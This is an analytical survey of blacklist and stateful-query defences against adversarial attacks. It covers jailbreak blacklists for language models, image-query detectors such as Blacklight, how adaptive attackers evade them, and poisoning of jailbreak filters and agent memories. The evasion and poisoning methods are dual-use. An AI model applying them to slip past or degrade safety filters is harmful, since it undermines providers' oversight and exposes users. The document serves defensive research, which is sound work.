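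Their second detector could supply a blacklist with entries in such cases. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system uses another model to separate the request from the text around it. It then inserts ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and marks the text as a reusable jailbreak if they produce five or more kinds of harmful answer. This caught 79 per cent of the effective GCG prompts and 51 per cent of the AutoDAN ones, and 95.9 per cent of effective jailbreaks in the main collection, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Because the detector tests the effect of an attack, it needs no earlier example. It also isolates the template, which is a better entry than the whole prompt. But the first attack still gets through, and with this false positive rate a human should probably check each entry before it starts blocking people.

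Entries also lose value when the model changes. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested jailbreaks from several online sources on small open models. Prompts from one source succeeded half the time, while those from the Reddit forum r/AIJailbreak never did, and the researchers describe some popular Reddit jailbreaks as outdated or patched. Blacklisting a prompt that the model already refuses adds no coverage but can still block legitimate inputs.

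Jaiswal and colleagues also tested a blacklist stored as a database of embeddings. On their larger model, about 25 to 30 per cent of a newer and harder set of attacks still succeeded. This shows that many attacks escaped a list of known ones, but it doesn't measure coverage, because the tests without defences used different prompts. They note that such a database needs continual updates and works poorly against attacks in new regions of the embedding space.

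### Storage and lookup

Storage rarely limits a list. The 13,811 embeddings in Alanova and colleagues' list take up about 57 megabytes at four bytes per number. Comparing a prompt with all of them requires about 14 million multiplications, which should take an ordinary processor a few milliseconds. A million entries would need about 4 gigabytes, and comparing every prompt with all of them could add a noticeable delay, so a defender would use locality-sensitive hashing or another approximate index at that size. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise describe the delay as moderate and greatest for large databases. An embedding list with a fixed radius is likely to have too many false positives long before it reaches a million entries.

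### Removing entries

An entry deserves its place while the attacks that only it stops are worth more than the legitimate inputs that only it blocks. Let *a* be the number of such attacks per day, *b* the number of such legitimate inputs, and *w* how many times worse it is to block a legitimate input than to let an attack through. The defender should keep the entry while

*a* > *wb*.

If *a* starts at *a*₀ and halves every *h* days as attackers move on, the entry stops being worthwhile after

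*h* × log₂(*a*₀ / *wb*) days.

Suppose an entry at first stops 10 attacks a day that no other entry would stop, and this number halves every week. It also blocks one legitimate input every ten days, which the defender considers ten times as bad as a missed attack. Then *wb* is 1, and the defender should remove the entry after about 23 days. An entry with no legitimate inputs near it can stay indefinitely.

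Measuring *a* and *b* is the hard part. The system has to record every entry that an input matches, since an entry with many matches may be redundant if its neighbours match the same inputs. Somebody also has to review a sample of the blocked inputs, because a rising number of matches could mean that an attack is spreading or that a harmless phrase has become popular, and the list blocks both.

The defender can't verify most entries individually, because confirming that an entry matches no more than 7 in 10 million legitimate inputs would take about 4 million legitimate inputs without a match. The worst entries are much easier to find. An entry that matches three inputs in a sample of 10,000 legitimate ones is probably hundreds of times over that limit, and the defender can remove it or narrow its radius. Mistaken entries, such as harmless prompts labelled as attacks, are likely to show up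 this way.

Removing near-duplicates is another option. On the English attack templates, a random quarter of Alanova and colleagues' list caught 82.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 94.0 per cent for the full list, and false positives fell from 1.8 to 0.7 per cent. Removing near-duplicates should reduce detection less than removing entries at random, though it also removes fewer false positives. For adding entries, Alanova and colleagues suggest grouping the attacks that the filter missed, having several language models check candidates from each group, and refreshing the list periodically, but they did not test this procedure.

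Removing entries purely by age is riskier. Phishers often put their pages on legitimate websites they have broken into. An entry for the whole domain also blocks the owner's pages, so it should be removed once the owner has cleaned the site. But Oest and colleagues found that phishers could reuse a domain for several attacks, and that blacklists could still be slow to list an evasive page on a previously seen domain. A defender who deletes an entry as soon as the page disappears can't use it to recognise the next phishing page on that domain.

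A compromise is to stop blocking inputs that match an old entry but keep checking for matches. If matches reappear, a reviewer can look at the first few and restore the entry within minutes. Retired entries still take up storage and search time, but they cause no false positives.

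## Can matching against all recent queries stop an attack in progress?

An attacker who needs thousands of queries to find one adversarial sample may be detectable long before finding it, while a blacklist still has nothing to match. Stateful defences can catch attackers at this stage by comparing each query with recent ones. Early versions detected every standard attack their designers ran against image classifiers, often by the second query. However, they also rejected many ordinary video frames, and attackers who adapted to these defences could evade them.

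### Why the attacker's queries look alike

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate the gradient of its error directly, but one who sees only outputs has to estimate it by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs. If the service returns only a label, most small changes leave the label the same, so one query reveals very little.

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a photograph of a dog as a ship. In the label-only version of the NES (natural evolution strategies) attack, the attacker starts from a photograph of a ship and gradually moves it towards the dog photograph while keeping the label "ship". To score an intermediate image, the attacker sends 50 slightly different versions of it and counts how many the classifier labels as ships. Each small step requires a gradient estimate, which takes four such scores, or 200 queries. In *Stateful Detection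 of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that NES needed an average of 325,200 queries, or about 1,600 steps, to produce one adversarial sample.

The 50 versions must be close together because the attack uses them to measure the classifier at one point. With the default settings, no pixel value changes by more than a thousandth of its range.

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from a picture of the target class and alternates small steps towards the original photograph with small random steps sideways, keeping only those after which the model still predicts the target class. It needed 14,720 queries on average, and most were close to earlier ones. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between consecutive queries for three attacks on ImageNet photographs. The average distance was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance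 between two photographs chosen at random.

### A separate store for each account

Chen and colleagues designed their defence for a service whose users need an account. Opening one takes some money or effort, because it requires something like a valid phone number or credit card. The defence stores each account's queries for a limited time and checks every new query against them.

The feature extractor is a neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues avoided comparing pixels directly because shifting or rotating a picture slightly changes nearly all of them. They trained the network on pairs of pictures, some showing the same photograph before and after a change such as a rotation, and others showing two different photographs. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the network's outputs for a matching pair, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ its outputs for a non-matching pair, training minimises

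‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²).

The first term pulls matching pictures together, and the second pushes different pictures apart if they are less than a distance *m* from each other.

For each new query *x*, the defence finds the 50 nearest queries *q*₁, …, *q*₅₀ in the account's store and averages their distances. Writing *E* for the trained network, the score is

(1/50) ∑ₖ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*q*ₖ)‖.

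If the score is below a threshold, the defence treats the query as part of an attack, clears the store and bans the account. A legitimate user may well send two similar photographs, but is less likely to send 51. Averaging over 50 neighbours therefore allowed a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the defence can't act on the first 50 queries.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At that threshold, a customer who sent all 50,000 training photographs in random order would trigger about 50 false alarms. If the service responded to alarms with bans, the first one would close the customer's account.

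In Chen and colleagues' 2019 tests, both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but NES triggered 6,377 detections on average and the Boundary Attack 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the store must refill with 50 queries after each detection. An attacker using the Boundary Attack would have needed about 288 accounts to make one adversarial sample. The stealthiest attacks they designed against their own defence still triggered 82 to 97 detections per success.

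The method needed little storage. The 256 numbers stored for each query take up 512 bytes, so a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the most that Google's image service then allowed, would fill 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours.

### One store for everybody

Li, Shan and colleagues objected that attackers can often obtain many accounts and continue from one where another was banned. Their defence, Blacklight, keeps one store of queries from all accounts and rejects each matching query without banning anyone. A customer whose query is wrongly rejected loses that answer but keeps the account. However, each new query must be compared with queries from every account, so the search must be fast.

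Blacklight makes a fingerprint of each picture in four steps:

1. Round the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, into steps of 50.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 consecutive values, called a window.
3. Add a secret random value to each window and compute a cryptographic hash.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order.

Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of the query's hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies, but Blacklight can match similar pictures because it hashes small pieces of each picture and requires only about half of the hashes to match.

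A miniature version can be worked by hand. Each picture has eight pixel values and each window covers three, which gives six windows per picture. Rounding divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder. The hash treats each window as a three-digit number, multiplies it by 37 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first picture's second window is 0, 1, 2, which becomes 12, and 12 × 37 = 444 leaves a remainder of 56. A picture's fingerprint is its three largest hashes, and two pictures match if they share more than half of them.

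| Picture | Pixel values | After rounding | Window hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 12, 30, 60, 110, 120, 160, 202, 220 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 37, 56, 52, 6, 25, 21 | 56, 52, 37 |
| Altered copy | 14, 28, 61, 107, 122, 158, 198, 223 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 37, 56, 52, 6, 85, 39 | 85, 56, 52 |
| Unrelated picture | 200, 180, 90, 40, 20, 130, 70, 10 | 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0 | 39, 24, 14, 74, 1, 10 | 74, 39, 24 |

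All eight values differ in the altered copy, but rounding removes every change except the one from 202 to 198. That change alters two of the six windows, and one of the new hashes, 85, replaces 37 in the fingerprint. The two fingerprints still share the hashes 56 and 52, so Blacklight would reject the second query. The unrelated picture's fingerprint shares no hashes with either.

A real CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and 3,053 windows, and one changed value affects at most 20 of them. If *D* of the *N* windows differ between two pictures, Li, Shan and colleagues prove that the chance of a match is at most

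∑ₖ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) × C(*D*, 50 − *k*) / C(*N*, 50), with *k* running from 26 to 50,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly chosen windows are unchanged. It is 99.8 per cent if 30 per cent of the windows differ, 44 per cent if half do, and 0.1 per cent if 70 per cent do. The rates they measured were close to this limit.

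The default noise in NES is far too small to change half the windows. It moves about one value in 400 across a rounding boundary, so about 95 per cent of 20-value windows stay the same. With much stronger noise, Blacklight is subject to the same limit on detection as any other rounding extractor.

### Detection in the 2020 tests

Li, Shan and colleagues compared the two defences on CIFAR-10 using five attacks: the Boundary Attack, two versions of NES, and two more efficient searches, ECO and HopSkipJump. The simulated attacker could switch accounts freely and make up to 100,000 queries. In each cell, the first figure is for the defence that keeps a store for each account and the second is for Blacklight.

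| Attack | Share of attack queries flagged | Queries until first detection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with probabilities | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% / 99.6% | 53 / 2 | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

The first defence flagged so few queries mainly because it clears its store after each detection, which limits it to flagging one query in 51, or 2 per cent. That would be enough if the attacker lost an account with every detection and accounts were expensive to replace. The comparison assumes accounts are free, which removes the only penalty this defence imposes. Blacklight's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the price of an account.

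Blacklight also detected every attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Detection took up to 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and at most 7 for the others. No attack succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. This is less impressive for handwritten digits, because four of the five attacks would have failed more than half the time within 100,000 queries even without a defence. The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing, because the typical attack needed only 760 to 6,447 queries without a defence.

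Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1 per cent. At 32 bytes per hash, each fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, three times as much as the 256 numbers in the earlier defence, and a million queries need about 2 gigabytes. But searching is faster, because a hash table leads directly to the stored queries that share a hash. Blacklight could check 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and the time barely rose as the store grew.

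The operator still has to empty the store of recent queries periodically, perhaps once a day. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that an attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the next daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) keeps the shared store and the rejection of single queries but compares images by a perceptual hash. These hashes should still match after slight colour changes that push many pixel values across Blacklight's rounding boundaries.

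### Legitimate queries can be nearly identical

The low false positive rates come from tests on collections of mostly unrelated photographs. A shop's security camera may send thousands of frames showing the same empty aisle, and a defence based only on similarity can't distinguish them from an attack.

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent each frame of 100 face videos as a separate query. Blacklight wrongly rejected 31.68 per cent of the frames and PIHA 23.66 per cent, although both had false positive rates well below 1 per cent on nearly all of the ordinary datasets in the same study. Either defence would be unusable for a customer analysing video.

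In another test, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera frames. It flagged all 100 with its settings for small images and 96 with its settings for large ones. After they tuned Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it flagged none of the sequences, but the number of attacks it detected fell from 100 out of 100 to 53 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. A stricter match rule therefore isn't much of a solution, because camera frames can be as similar to each other as an attacker's queries.

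Exempting known cameras would help, but an attacker could then try to send queries through an exempt account. Limiting the store to one account's queries wouldn't help, because a camera's frames would normally all come from the same account.

### Attacks that leave little to match

Some attacks need very few queries. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated them by keeping only a small, evenly spaced sample of the queries in each recorded run. With 50 queries kept per run, Blacklight still detected at least 89 per cent of the runs of every attack type. With ten kept, it detected all the ECO runs but only 48 per cent of the Boundary runs and 31 per cent of the label-only NES runs. The remaining queries were farther apart, and there were fewer chances for two of them to match.

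An attacker who prepares the adversarial sample on another model may need only one query to the target. Both Chen and colleagues and Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences can't detect such transferred attacks. They suggest adding a classifier trained on adversarial samples made for several other networks. In Chen and colleagues' test, this training cut the success rate of one simple transferred attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent. It also nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary photographs, from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent, which is a serious drawback unless transferred attacks are common.

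Attackers who will accept any error have an even easier task. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time, so an attacker trying ordinary photographs at random, which need not resemble one another, would expect to find a mistake after about 13.

A stateful defence tuned to attacks on images would probably also have missed most of the probes from the indiscriminate attackers in Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 experiment. Their 1,000 probes would give the defence plenty of time to act, but the probes were widely scattered. Even the smallest noise in the Anchor Points search was about 100 times the maximum default change in NES.

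Even attacks that make many queries can avoid most matches without being designed to. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests, Blacklight flagged only 3 per cent of Boundary Attack queries on ImageNet, compared with 95 per cent in the 2020 tests. This may be because the attacker accepted any wrong label in 2024 but needed a particular one in 2020. On SurFree, a newer attack that doesn't estimate gradients, Blacklight flagged 3 to 16 per cent of queries across the four collections.

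Attackers who adapt to the defence do better still. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised the attack success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent on several datasets.

### Judging a whole run of queries

Blacklight and PIHA judge each query by its single closest match. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by keeping every query just outside the match radius, even if hundreds of them together form an obvious pattern. Later defences look for patterns across queries. *Mind the Gap* (2025), for example, analyses the changes from one query to the next.

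Li, Zhang and colleagues build a graph in which each point is a query. The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one and weights the link by the share of hash values the two have in common. If their similarity is below a threshold estimated from legitimate queries, the system adds the new query without a link, so that unrelated pictures don't join into one large group.

The system gives each connected group a score equal to the sum of its link weights. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each sharing 40 per cent of its hash values with the closest earlier one. No query would reach a threshold of 50 per cent, but the group would have 199 links and a score of about 80. Two nearly identical holiday photographs would form a group with a score of just under 1. Averaging the link weights instead would give the photographs the higher score.

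Next, the system uses Grubbs's test, a statistical test for outliers, to find groups with exceptionally high scores. The test divides the gap between the highest score and the mean by the standard deviation,

(*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Y*ₘₑₐₙ) / *s*,

and compares the result with a critical value. The system repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

A camera that sends hundreds of similar frames can also have a high score, so the last step checks the group's shape. Many attacks send a cluster of queries around one point, take a step, and send another cluster around the new point, which leaves a branching trail. A small neural network learns to distinguish these trails from groups of legitimate queries. It runs only on groups of more than 15 queries, because smaller ones don't have enough structure.

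Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six standard attacks and four image collections, with attack queries making up 1 per cent of the traffic. They then repeated the attacks in the adapted form that Feng and colleagues had introduced. The table gives averages, except for the video frames.

| Measure | Blacklight | PIHA | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of standard attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
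| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries until first detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate of adapted attacks | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |
| Video frames wrongly flagged | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |

Blacklight's average false positive rate is misleading, because most of it comes from one result of 13 per cent on handwritten digits. On the other three collections, its rate was never above 0.14 per cent. The new system's improvements on adapted attacks and video frames are much larger and more important. It was also faster than the other two systems, because it keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moves the others to disk.

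The system responds more slowly, so a quick attack can succeed before a group of queries is large enough for the network to assess. Adapted versions of two attacks succeeded 20 and 18 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to images that the attacks could alter successfully within ten queries.

The good results also depend on careful preparation. The network was trained on recorded runs of the same attack methods that the main test used, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar method. On HopSkipJump attacks, removing the network raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.29 per cent. Removing the threshold for links made detection fail completely on ImageNet. Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the feature extractor and tuning the settings for each service. They also designed the graph after the adapted attacks used to test it already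 existed. The 4.08 per cent may therefore be too low for attackers who try to avoid leaving a recognisable trail.

The system resets its graph every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who stopped at the first detection each day would need 333 days on average, because the standard attacks averaged 6,721 queries and were detected after about 20. But some attacks need far fewer queries. SurFree needed only 167 on CIFAR-10, where the system took 45 to detect it, so by the same calculation the attacker would need about four days. Resetting the graph less often would slow this attacker, but storage grows in proportion to the number of queries.

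### Using the order of the model's outputs

Lee and colleagues address the camera problem by also examining the classifier's answers. During an attack, the probability that the classifier gives to the original class tends to drift, because each query depends on earlier answers. Successive stills from a fixed camera may be as similar as attack queries, but their probabilities should mostly vary at random. The defender can see these probabilities even if the service sends users only a label.

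Their method has two phases. The first resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely and with some randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out how large a change will escape a match. It also accepts quite weak matches. On ImageNet, a query counts as similar if more than 7 of its 75 sampled windows match stored ones. This catches more attacks but also flags many more legitimate queries, which the second phase is meant to clear.

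Once a run contains 15 similar queries, the second phase takes the class predicted for the first one and lists its probability for every query in order. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a sequence depend on those before them. If ρₖ is the correlation between values *k* places apart in a sequence of length *n*, the test adds up

*n*(*n* + 2) ∑ₖ ρₖ² / (*n* − *k*)

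over several values of *k*. With 15 queries and only *k* = 1, a correlation of 0.7 gives 8.9. A random sequence would give a result that high only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.7, which random variation would equal or exceed about 39 per cent of the time. The method flags a run if this probability, the *p*-value, is below 2.5 per cent, so it would flag the first run and clear the second.

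Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 300 legitimate ones on each of two image collections. The legitimate sequences were split equally between unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture and successive camera stills. The method flagged every attack sequence and no legitimate ones. Lee and colleagues had set its thresholds using only one of the five types of attack, so it also detected four types it had not been tuned on.

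The camera result is promising, but it covers only 100 sequences per collection, and some cameras show scenes that don't vary at random. A van approaching a traffic camera, or a garden getting dark, could make the probabilities drift steadily. The test detects any such dependence, whatever the cause, so the method might flag an ordinary run.

Another experiment mixed individual attack queries into 7,000 legitimate ones. The method found practically all the attack queries on both collections, with average false positive rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. These results are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues define both the detection rate and the false positive rate here as shares of the flagged queries, yet the two don't add up to 1, as such shares must. If 0.06 is instead a share of the legitimate queries, as they define it elsewhere, the method would wrongly flag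 60,000 of every million legitimate queries. The legitimate queries included 2,000 camera stills, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer errors, but even a tenth of that rate would be too high for most services.

The evidence on adapted attacks is also limited. Lee and colleagues tested only the first phase, with two attacks and 20 pictures from each collection. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with 20 attempts the true success rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Their attacks also seem weaker than those in the 2024 study. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, their adapted Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump never succeeded, while Li, Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 98 and 82 per cent for the same methods.

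## What can an attacker do who knows about the list?

The attacker in the 2017 test did not know that a blacklist existed. An attacker who does know can place new attacks farther apart, watch which inputs the system blocks, or try to get legitimate inputs blacklisted so that the system blocks them too. Each tactic has a drawback for the attacker, and the defender can influence how large it is.

### Farther apart but less accurate

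An attacker who spreads attacks out has to move them away from inputs the classifier is known to accept, so more of them fail. Sethi and Kantardzic measured this on the Credit, Theorem and Spambase datasets by raising the noise in the Anchor Points attack above its usual 0.1. As the noise grew, the attacks moved farther from their neighbours, but their success rate against the classifier dropped quickly. After comparing Anchor Points with the Reverse Engineering attack at a noise setting of 0.5, they advised attackers who want more spread to switch to Reverse Engineering.

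An attacker may have to give up very little accuracy to escape the list if the classifier is linear. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can push an attack across it, and that part has the same standard deviation whatever the number of features, *d*, while the distance between variants grows with √*d*. The table shows the effect for an accepted input that lies 0.3 from the boundary, with 8 features and the match radius of 0.28 from the 2017 test. The calculation leaves out the mixing step and the limits on feature values.

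| Noise | Attacks that the classifier now rejects | Chance that one entry catches a variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 0.01% |

Doubling the noise costs the attacker about 7 attacks in 100 and makes a match with any one entry about 80 times less likely.

Adding noise makes many more attacks fail if the classifier restricts every feature separately. Suppose there are 60 features, each with a limit 0.3 away from the accepted input. An attack has to stay inside all 60 limits, and the share that does so falls from 92 per cent with noise of 0.1 to under 2 per cent with noise of 0.2. Such a strict classifier would make it difficult to escape a blacklist by adding noise, although the attacks that do get past the classifier are harder to blacklist.

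### Limiting probes

Reverse Engineering attackers can improve their accuracy by probing more, but on the same three datasets the gains levelled off at about 1,500 probes, with a success rate near 85 per cent. Further probes barely changed the spread either. Most of the improvement over the main test's 1,000 probes was on Spambase.

A limit on probes therefore has to be low to have any effect. Cutting an allowance from 10,000 to 2,000 would not hinder this attacker. A limit of a few hundred might, and Sethi and Kantardzic consider Anchor Points the better method for an attacker with few probes. A low limit could therefore push attackers towards Anchor Points attacks, which the blacklist was much better at stopping. Nobody has tested a probe limit and a blacklist together, but each should make the other more useful.

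To work, the limit on probes must apply to the attacker, but a service can usually apply it only to an account. An attacker who needs 1,500 probes and is allowed 50 per account can use 30 accounts. A mail service would also struggle to set a limit of a few hundred messages, since a shop with a newsletter exceeds that in one morning. No limit affects the tests that the attacker runs on a substitute model.

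### What a ban reveals

When a system blocks an input or bans an account, the attacker learns that something was too close to what the system had stored. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* estimates how much an attacker learns this way. Its defence uses a secret neural network to compare each query with 50 earlier ones from the same account, so the bans are the attacker's only evidence of how the network works.

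An attacker could send 51 queries from a new account and see whether the ban comes. This gives at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The attacker can learn more from the moment at which the ban comes. Suppose the attacker sends 50 queries to fill the store, and each later query has a probability *p* of causing a ban. The attacker then sends 1/*p* further queries on average, and their number carries

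[−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] / *p* bits.

An attacker learns the most per query when *p* is about 1/18, which gives 5.6 bits for 68 queries. Chen and colleagues point out that copying a model typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. If the attacker needed 10,000 bits, they would need about 1,800 accounts and 122,000 queries at that rate.

The service can reduce the leak by delaying the ban. For example, it can ban an account only when the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, about a million, a ban can happen at only 21 possible moments, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. But an attack detected at the 65th query then continues until the 128th. The attacker gets up to twice as many queries from each account and might need only half as many accounts. If the service uses a finer schedule,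 where each possible moment is 10 per cent later than the last, the attacker gets at most 10 per cent more queries and each ban reveals at most 6.7 bits.

These figures understate how effective the delays are. The 5.6 bits are an average for an attacker who is sparing with queries, while 4.4 and 6.7 are upper limits for one willing to send a million queries from each account. The next table compares the schedules on the same basis. The figures per 1,000 queries, and the 20 bits for an immediate ban, are calculated from the schedules. The last column is for the most effective attack Chen and colleagues found, which triggered 97 detections per success.

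| When the ban takes effect | Most information per account | Most information per 1,000 queries | Accounts needed for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20 bits | 82 bits | 97 |
| At the next 10 per cent step | 6.7 bits | 42 bits | 88 |
| At the next power of two | 4.4 bits | 16 bits | about 49 |

The 10 per cent schedule looks like the better choice. It halves the leak per query with little downside for the defender. The other schedule protects a network that was already hard to copy, but it also halves the number of accounts an attacker has to buy.

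With a blacklist, an attacker doesn't have to fill a store of 50 queries, so every query can reveal up to one bit. That is about 12 times the rate for the stateful defence with immediate bans. A spammer whose message arrived yesterday but bounces today can guess that somebody has listed it.

### The price of an account

Bans work only if replacing an account requires something, such as a fee or a new phone number. Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker who avoids bans by using one account patiently. They assume this attacker knows in advance which queries would trigger a detection.

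If the service stores queries for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait 100 hours at each of the 97 points where a detection would occur, which takes more than a year. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can flush the store each time with 10,000 unrelated queries. At the price of Google's image service at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that costs about $1,500 in total, compared with about $20 for the attack without the defence. The provider pays at most 14 cents a month in storage for a user who constantly sends as many queries as the service allows, and under a tenth of a cent for the 10,000-query store.

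The $1,500 also limits how far a service can deter attackers by making accounts more expensive. An attacker who accepts the bans has to buy 97 accounts, so once an account costs more than about $15, the patient method is cheaper and raising the price further has no effect. In practice this threshold is probably higher, because real attackers don't know which queries will trigger a detection. A service that stores queries by time makes the patient method slow instead of expensive, which may be better against an attacker with plenty of money.

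Legitimate customers face these barriers too. Few people would pay $15 to open an email account, and phone or card checks turn away some honest customers.

### Silent responses

A service can also hide its decisions. A mail server could accept a listed message and never deliver it, and an image service could answer a suspicious query with a wrong label. Sethi and Kantardzic mention deceiving attackers as a promising direction for defenders. A Reverse Engineering attacker who received false answers would train the substitute model on them and might not notice until the campaign failed.

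A spammer can detect silent blocking by opening an inbox at the same service and checking what arrives, but an honest sender has no reason to do this. If the list wrongly matches a job application, the applicant doesn't know to resend it and the employer doesn't know to look for it. Nobody complains, so the defender loses one of the main ways to discover a bad entry.

Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the detection. If the service keeps answering truthfully until the ban, the attacker can use those answers. For spam, the delay would also let more messages through unless the service silently blocked them. Silent blocking is easier to justify for a few hours before a ban than as the normal treatment of every match.

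### Getting legitimate inputs listed

An attacker can also try to make the list block other people. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) studies systems that watch a network for worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) and automatically write filters against them. In an allergy attack, somebody makes harmless traffic look like part of a worm, so the system writes a filter that blocks the harmless traffic.

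Chung and Mok tried this on Autograph, using requests for three university web pages as the harmless traffic. Two machines imitated infected ones and sent fragments of the requests. Autograph has a list of harmless content that it must not use in filters, and Chung and Mok had put the three requests on it, along with requests for five related pages. At least 80% of attempts still produced a harmful filter in every configuration where the fragments were long enough to use, as they report in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006). Many of the filters would have blocked all web requests from Internet Explorer. The experiment used recorded traffic without the background activity of a real network, so a live attack might have needed more machines.

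Autograph was vulnerable because it classified machines by how they connected and then built filters from whatever they sent. A blacklist has the same weakness if it adds inputs because of who sent them. If a mail service blacklists every message from a banned account, a spammer can send copies of a bank's genuine notices before the ban and get those blacklisted too.

Chung and Mok thought that another system, Vigilante, would resist the attack. Vigilante detects an input that takes control of a program, replays the attack in isolation, and blocks only inputs that would have the same effect. Similarly, a blacklist could add an input only after confirming that this particular input did harm.

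### Correctly labelled attacks can still cause false positives

Confirming each attack does not fully solve the problem. In *Paragraph*, a paper from the same conference, Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker can mislead a learned filter even if every training sample has the right label. The attacker takes features that occur together in a small share of legitimate inputs and adds them to real attacks. For spam, the researchers suggest adding words that someone would expect in a job offer.

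Suppose all the spam contains a telltale phrase that appears in one legitimate email in 100,000. Each spam message also contains three words from a set of ten that are typical of job offers, so each word appears in 30 per cent of spam. If each appears in 5 per cent of legitimate mail, a simple Bayesian filter gives each word a score of 6 and the phrase a score of 100,000, then multiplies the scores of those it finds in a message. The spam scores 6³ × 100,000, or about 22 million. A genuine job offer with all ten words but not the phrase scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the spam also blocks the job offer. Newsome and colleagues add that a careful user might hesitate to mark such messages as spam, in which case the filter never learns about them.

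A blacklist is less exposed to this because it doesn't combine evidence from different samples, and each entry affects only inputs within its match radius. But an attacker can still write spam using a company's genuine email template. The defender correctly lists the spam, and the entry then blocks the company's own mail unless its radius is very narrow.

### Filters and memories for language models

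The same problem has returned with filters that learn from recent jailbreaks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines attacks on a method that retrains a filter on synthetic examples. An attacker can aim to make the filter flag so many harmless prompts that the provider can't use it, or to make it flag most prompts on a single subject, such as molecular biology. The narrower the subject, the less likely the provider is to notice, because the average false positive rate hardly changes.

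*Membrane* (2026) tests a defence closer to a blacklist. The system protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, by consulting a memory of safe and unsafe examples. The memory started clean, and the researchers then mislabelled up to 20 per cent of the entries added to it. When the attacker could only influence the feedback from which the system learns, false refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. Attempts to get harmful requests accepted had less effect, raising the attack success rate from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. The system rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and a checking step removed at least a third of those it did retrieve.

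An attacker with full authority to write to the memory raised false refusals to 32.1 per cent, concentrated on topics the attacker chose. When the researchers gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight, the poisoned entries no longer came up, and both error rates returned to about their original levels. An entry recording a real new attack would presumably also have little effect until somebody vetted it, so the safeguard brings back some of the delay that an automatic memory is supposed to remove.

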